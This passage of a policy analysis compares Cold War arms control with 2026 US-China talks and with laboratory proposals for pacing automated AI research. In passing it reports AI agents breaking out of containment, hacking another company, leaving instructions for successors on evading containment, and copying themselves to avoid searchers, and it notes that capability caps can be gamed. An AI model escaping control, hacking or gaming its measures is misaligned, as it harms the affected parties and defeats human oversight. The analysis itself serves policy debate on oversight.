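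The convention's final text left out a British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection, according to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where both superpowers had a veto. France abstained from the UN vote on the convention, partly because it considered the controls inadequate.

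France was right to worry. According to CISSM, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its germ weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing. Much of the programme operated behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Outsiders grew suspicious after an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The West learned much more when a leading scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

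Even then the cover-up continued. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) concludes from internal documents that Soviet officials lied to each other as well as to the world, and misled even Mikhail Gorbachev. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, 17 years after the convention came into force. Likewise, a leader could sincerely promise not to automate AI research without knowing what the country's laboratories were doing.

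The case is also evidence against the hope that unilateral restraint will win over a rival. Other countries welcomed Nixon's decision, and several made similar commitments. But as Zilinskas points out, the Soviet government decided at about the same time to do essentially the opposite.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI research resembles biology more than missile defence. The US Defense Intelligence Agency complained that disease research for peaceful purposes was virtually indistinguishable from research for weapons. Similarly, the same AI agents and chips can improve shopping software or train the agents' successor. Large data centres are easier to find than germ laboratories, but the work inside them is just as hard to identify. AI inspectors would also often have to deal with private companies, whereas nuclear weapons belonged to governments.

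Negotiators could spend nearly four years arguing about the speed of interceptors because the technology changed fairly slowly. AI could advance much faster because, unlike nuclear weapons, AI systems could design their successors. With the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, four years of talks would cover 40 years' worth of progress, and five years would be far too long to settle a dispute like the one over Krasnoyarsk.

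The duty to make a weapon harmless would also be harder to fulfil for an escaped AI, which, unlike a missing warhead, could copy itself and try to avoid the people looking for it. Its owner might need help from every country whose computers it had reached, so an agreement between two rivals would not be enough.

*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's CISAC, objects to any comparison between AI and a nuclear attack. It warns that making the comparison uncritically could encourage the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race, and suggests nuclear winter as a better comparison. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world, so the attacker would suffer even if nobody fired back. Similarly, a state that lost control of its AI would be in danger even if no rival responded.

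## How far have governments and laboratories gone towards recognising such a line?

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to keep AI research under human direction. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. Their leaders had spoken of human control and "guardrails", but had published nothing that defines either term. Only AI companies and think tanks have put forward limits that refer to automated research, and these remain proposals.

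### What the two governments agreed in September

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. They signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*), but The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that they agreed to start a dialogue between their governments.

Neither side seemed ready to go much further before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, rejected a pause two weeks before the visit. The Center for American Progress quotes him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." On 24 September Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026)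 reports that officials from the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue.

The visit produced eight points of agreement, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The two sides agreed to set up an AI dialogue, to meet again in November and to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) has nearly the same wording, so both governments have put at least this much in writing. The AI point covers "risks and benefits" but does not mention automated research, self-improvement or loss of control.

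The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI of every kind, so the title does not amount to an acknowledgement that superintelligence is coming. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides agreed to use the term. Xinhua's English list uses "AI" instead.

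Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents was more specific, because it described the events that each superpower had to report. On a narrow reading of "AI incidents", Washington might have to warn Beijing only when an American system attacked a Chinese network. The July break-out at OpenAI might not count. Agents quietly designing their successor inside a laboratory would not count either, because nothing would have happened outside the laboratory yet.

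A government also cannot report what it does not know about. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took a week to notice that its agent was hacking another company.

### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article does not report that Trump agreed to this, though it does report that both sides agreed to an action plan for their relationship as a whole.

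Trump announced more than Xinhua did. He said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses the word "minimum" instead. No text has been published, so outsiders cannot tell which word is right or what the guardrails would forbid. At the same meeting Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He may have very few guardrails in mind.

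The next day Bessent described a separate understanding about armed forces. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first said humans should take part in "any" military decision made with AI, and later spoke only of major military operations. An officer who let AI pick the targets for a small raid would violate only the first version. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military AI, and neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

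The understanding did little to reassure China about American intentions. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and earlier that week the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

### Restrictions on American companies

The United States has gone further in restricting its own companies than in reaching agreements with China. According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration has built up a secret licensing system for frontier models. The administration used export controls to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks, and it got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Chinese models that anyone can download are exempt.

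Here Washington has restricted its own companies rather than a rival's. The companies lost weeks of sales, so the restrictions are better evidence than a speech that Washington is willing to act. But they apply only when a company wants to release a model. A laboratory could use an unreleased model to design its successor, use the successor to design the next one, and ask for a licence only at the end. And because the system is secret, Chinese officials cannot check how strictly Washington applies it.

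### What the laboratories have offered

In July, employees of AI companies wrote a letter asking for ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. Their endorsement is the closest leading developers have come to publicly acknowledging that automated research is what may need limiting, although the letter does not define pacing.

The Center for American Progress quotes later statements by Anthropic and OpenAI explaining their positions. Anthropic wants the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. The word "lawful" matters because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote about pacing recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself without human help, and favoured coordinating to slow down "as needed".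 Neither company began a formal pause. Each offers to accept limits if others do, which is reasonable in a trust dilemma but doesn't settle who would go first.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a more detailed proposal, which The Next Web describes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Laboratories would agree on successive limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and revise them over time. A developer whose model reached a limit would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The proposal would bind OpenAI and its competitors, but it would bind a Chinese laboratory only if that laboratory joined. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

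They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, an idea of Pachocki's. Perplexity depends on the probabilities that a model gives to the words that actually come next in a text. If these are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had guessed among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so each limit would be a perplexity that a model may not go below until its developer has shown that the model is safe.

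Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offering to work with OpenAI. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer could make its model less sure of every word without changing which word it ranks first. If the probability the model gave to each correct word fell from 80 per cent to 50, its perplexity on those words would rise from 1.25 to 2.

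Kaplan also warned that the measure would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at research without making it better at predicting text, so a laboratory that had reached the limit would have good reason to use it more. A limit based on perplexity might therefore encourage the kind of training in which models learn to earn rewards in unintended ways.

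### Why a cap on capability is a different line

Even a perfect measure of capability would not show whether people had lost oversight. A laboratory could stay well below the capability cap while letting AI agents choose, run and check every experiment, so that nobody there understands the work. Another could build a model that exceeds the cap even though its staff directed and checked every step and still know what they are doing.

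A cap does have the advantage of limiting how far one country can get ahead, which also addresses the fear of domination. It would also interrupt a fully automated laboratory, which would have to stop at the next limit while people examined its safeguards. If they also tested whether staff understood how the model had been built, the cap would help enforce the line, because a laboratory that had automated everything would fail and could not continue until its staff understood the work.

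The timing of examinations would depend on the distance between limits. If a model in an automated laboratory could go from one limit to the next in a week, people might lose the ability to stop it before the next examination. Setting the limits closer together would reduce this danger, but each extra limit would add a delay.

### Proposals for governments

In its plan, published shortly before the September dialogue, the Center for American Progress wanted the American and Chinese governments to define a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, which would oblige both to slow development. The phrase comes from China Central Television, the state broadcaster, which had asked for such threats to be distinguished from ordinary technological competition. Using a Chinese phrase would make the definition harder for Beijing to dismiss as an American trick, though the two governments would still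 have to agree on what it covers.

The September summit delivered only part of the plan. The two governments agreed on the emergency channel that the Center for American Progress had asked for, and on a date for more talks. They did not announce a definition of a genuine threat, a working group on pacing or a promise to publish research on controlling AI, and the two presidents issued no joint statement about loss of control. The plan postponed its limits on AI research until after the definition, which does not yet exist.

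China Central Television had also asked the United States to prove that any rules would apply equally to its own companies. The Center for American Progress replies that the United States has mostly done this already. It cites the licensing system, investigations of OpenAI by state attorneys general, and an Illinois law that will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. That overstates the progress, since one of these measures is secret and the Illinois audits have not begun.

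The Center for American Progress thinks the Chinese Communist Party has a selfish reason to take part, because a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's rule. It adds that the party probably expects such a system to come from an American laboratory and believes its own laboratories are under control. If so, Beijing would want a line imposed on American developers and would see little need to bind Chinese ones.

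Fist and colleagues at the think tank IFP propose a trigger closer to the danger. They would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. When a company passed a threshold, the American government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as spreading existing AI more widely or making automated research safer. The measure would apply to American companies first, and it is milder than a ban because progress might still be much faster than today's.

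One of their reasons for concern is a report that an OpenAI model left instructions for future models on how to get round the company's containment. They say it is still unclear where these instructions are and what they contain. If a model like that were put in charge of building its successor, it would have far more opportunity to weaken the safeguards.

Fist and colleagues also want the United States to use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. The dialogue now exists, so officials could start at their next meeting. The United States could do much of the preparation without China's consent. Fist and colleagues recommend at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body, and a data centre designed so that outsiders can verify what it does.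 But their 23 recommendations also include tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead. Chinese officials would probably notice those controls first, as they did with Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit organisation, has concentrated on dialogue and early warning. The institute's Steven Kelly took part in the April trip to Shanghai and Beijing, where Kelly and colleagues spoke at conferences and met officials and industry representatives in private. Under Kelly's method, analysts who saw an early sign of a loss of control would alert their own government. The method does not require either state to stop anything. The institute also has a programme to develop ways of overseeing models capable of recursive self-improvement.

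Other proposals do not depend on a warning. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested a global convention. The agreement proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues and the AI Futures Project's five-year pause would both impose limits from the start and require each government to enforce them on its own laboratories. These two plans come closest to a shared line, but they would also require the most of two leaders who, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), have rebuffed calls to slow down.

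### The sceptics' case

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) explains how little the September agreement does. The dialogue and the channel would not hold back AI development in either country or change the balance of power between them, and they come with no enforcement or verification. Lonergan therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation between rivals, rather than as arms control, which would require more.

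Both countries also have strong reasons to keep going. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and notes that China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, agree that neither country is ready to slow down, although they think the two still have plenty to discuss. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) expresses similar doubt, though its full title also advises against counting the two leaders out.

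The Cold War hotline was also a confidence-building measure, and supporters of the talks can point out that real limits followed it. But the ABM Treaty came nearly nine years after the hotline, and at that pace a first treaty on AI would come in 2035. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to have fully automated their research by 2028. Under a simple METR forecast that Fist and colleagues cite, which is slower, AI would still do more than 99 per cent of research tasks by 2032.

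Diplomacy can move faster than it did then. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, and Trump went from leaving AI "exactly where it is" to speaking of "joint guardrails" in only eight weeks. But he could reverse himself again just as quickly, and a few words to reporters will not restrain a laboratory. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to talk regularly, which would depend less on one president's changing views.

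### Comparing the steps with the three conditions

A shared line needs two governments that fear losing control, a rule that addresses that danger, and people who can still stop the work when the rule applies.

| Step | Do both governments fear losing control? | Does the rule match the danger? | Could people still stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September dialogue and channel (agreed) | It gives them a way to find out | Barely, since nobody has defined an incident | Only if someone reports early enough |
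| Shenzhen guardrails (announced) | The leaders' words suggest some concern | Unknown | Unknown |
| Military understanding (announced) | It does not require this | No | It does not deal with research |
| OpenAI's cap (proposed) | Companies could start without them | Partly | Yes, if the limits are close together |
| Center for American Progress's definition (proposed) | They would have to discuss it | Depends on the definition | Depends on how early it applies |
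| IFP's thresholds (proposed) | Not at first, but joint guidelines would need it | Yes | Yes, if the thresholds are low enough |
| Warning signs (proposed) | They might help to persuade sceptics | They do not set a limit | They would give people more time |
| Treaty or joint pause (proposed) | Both would need to, or one would be looking for a way out | Yes, if it covers research as well as computing power | Yes, if governments sign soon |

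No government backs the best-designed rules, and the steps governments have taken contain hardly any. The incident channel would be the easiest of these steps to improve because both sides have already agreed to it. They could agree that agents starting to train a successor without permission counts as an incident, even if the agents have attacked nobody. Each government would then need a way to learn of such cases from its own companies, which would be useful whether or not it trusted the other government to report them.

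An agreement of this kind would put the subject into an official text for the first time. It would not forbid automated research, and a laboratory would have nothing to report if its managers had given permission. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
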